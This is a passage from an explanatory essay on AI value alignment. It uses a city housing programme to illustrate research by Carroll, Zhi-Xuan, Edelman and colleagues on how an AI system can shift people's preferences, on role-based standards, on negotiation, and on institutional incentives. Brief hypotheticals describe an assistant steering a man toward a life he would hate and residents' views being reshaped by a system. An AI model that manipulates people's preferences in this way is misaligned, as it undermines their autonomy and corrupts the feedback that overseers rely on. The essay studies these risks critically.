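| Those they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop better ones |
| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | It may be able to do almost nothing |
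| Those at each moment, with no regard for the future | Some influence pays off at once |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those they could come to hold, if each favours the action over inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

Using people's initial preferences can still change what they want, although it looks like the safest option because the system gains nothing from the change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate living as one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there. Regular retraining may not help either, because people whose views have shifted may confirm the new ones, as the residents who now accept 45.1 flats would.

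The last option in the table is the most cautious, but it treats doing nothing as a neutral baseline. In a housing programme, doing nothing means leaving flats empty or keeping the old list, and residents get used to that too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice.

Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which prove that each choice can fail but not how often it would. The examples assume that the developer knows exactly what people prefer and how their preferences change, so more data alone would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of whose wishes count.

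### Standards for a housing officer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment and think an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A housing system might have the duties of a good housing officer, who applies the published criteria, gives rejected applicants a reason and corrects her mistakes. Survey answers would still be useful evidence about these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much existing training already works this way, because the people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

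Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate questions that a housing officer's role doesn't settle, such as whether people in shelters should get 40 flats or 50. Each group has to be able to accept the agreement, which averaging their preferences wouldn't ensure. The groups don't have to share a single scale of value, so people on the waiting list and people in shelters may accept the same rule for different reasons.

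Whether the agreement is fair depends on where the negotiation starts. If the city will keep giving 40 flats to people in shelters until the groups agree, those people gain from any higher number and may settle for 42. Everyone else may prefer 42 to a long dispute. Everyone then benefits compared with the starting point, but that starting point resulted from a staff shortage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that on some theories mutual benefit is enough if the original bargaining position was fair, which it wasn't here. They lean towards a stricter test, which requires the city to justify the rule to each group on grounds that no one could reasonably reject, so the city could not defend the rule by telling a group that it had no better alternative.

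The groups may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a system could follow the rules people *would* agree to, or each group could run its own system where this does little harm to others. Separate systems don't help with housing, because two households can't both have the same flat. Hypothetical agreement is more promising, but somebody has to guess what people would accept, and they will probably favour the groups they know best. The city therefore needs a way to decide without agreement, such as a vote of the elected council. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say their proposal needs democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems, as well as better software.

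A written standard makes the feedback problem easier to detect. Suppose the groups agree on 50 flats because about half of the city's most urgent cases are in shelters, and they record that reason. If residents later say 45, officials can check whether that proportion has fallen. If it hasn't, they have grounds to suspect that residents have got used to the system. They couldn't make this check if the developer had stored only the number 50.

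### Aligning the housing office too

Even software that follows an agreed standard can do harm if the office that runs it has other goals. Edelman and colleagues use the term "full-stack alignment" for aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. They describe how a social media user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for the company and "quarterly revenue" for its investors. In the city, a family's wish for a secure home might become "flats filled per month" in the office's reports. If the city paid the supplier by that measure, the supplier would have a reason to favour applicants who are easy to place.

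For consumer markets, Edelman and colleagues propose intermediaries that would pay companies according to how much their customers benefit. A city could similarly pay its supplier for tenants who were still securely housed two years later. This would be an improvement, but the supplier could raise its income by choosing applicants who were likely to stay anyway, so the city would still have to check who got the flats.

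Edelman and colleagues also recommend moral graph elicitation, a method Klingefjord and colleagues developed for finding out what people value. In an interview with a language model, participants describe what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. A resident who starts with "locals first" might say she looks at whether a child can stay at the same school. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one such value to another in a particular situation has become wiser. The researchers combine these judgements into a network and look for the values that people tend to regard as wiser.

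In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but the questions were about how a chatbot should answer people in difficult situations, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. The participants didn't stand to lose anything as important as a flat. People who do might judge the process more harshly, especially if the interviewer had talked them out of their first answer.

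Finally, Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use such models of people's values to negotiate for the public when decisions come too fast for ordinary politics. They list as an open question how such systems would remain democratically legitimate. A programme that fills 100 flats a year doesn't need this kind of negotiation, because it has time to hold a vote.

### Capture, injustice and appeals

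Negotiation favours people who can attend. A tenants' association may have a lawyer and a regular meeting room, while people in shelters move often and may never receive the invitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest methods that give more weight to those whom a decision affects most, or even all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The second method would be risky here because the old practice of 40 flats would survive if every group could block a change. Reserving seats for people who have lived in shelters seems safer than giving groups vetoes, though it doesn't guarantee equal influence.

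Surveys can also be captured, because somebody has to choose the questions, and residents are less likely to notice a slanted survey than a one-sided public meeting.

Models based on measured norms can reproduce discrimination. If most residents consider it inappropriate to give flats to refugees, a system that follows this norm will turn refugees away. Frequent updating helps only if opinion improves, and does harm if it worsens. The city therefore needs some rules that no survey can change, such as a ban on discrimination, alongside others that it reviews regularly. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the fixed rules give one set of views a privileged position. The city would have to choose and defend these rules, but it would at least do so in public.

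The best argument for a fixed function is that applicants can check it. A woman who sees that she has 15 points and needed 18 can point out that the office has missed one of her children. If the weights follow public opinion from month to month, she might qualify in March and fail in September even though nothing in her life has changed. The function must also be readable, because a neural network trained once and never updated would be just as hard for her to challenge as one that changed every week.

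The city could keep this advantage and still allow for change by publishing a simple points table based on the agreed standard, leaving it in force for a year, and changing it only on an announced date and for stated reasons. Officials would still survey residents, but they would compare the allocations with the agreed standard as well as with the latest answers. If the standard sets aside 50 flats for people in shelters and they get 40, officials should report a shortfall of ten, even if no one complains that year.
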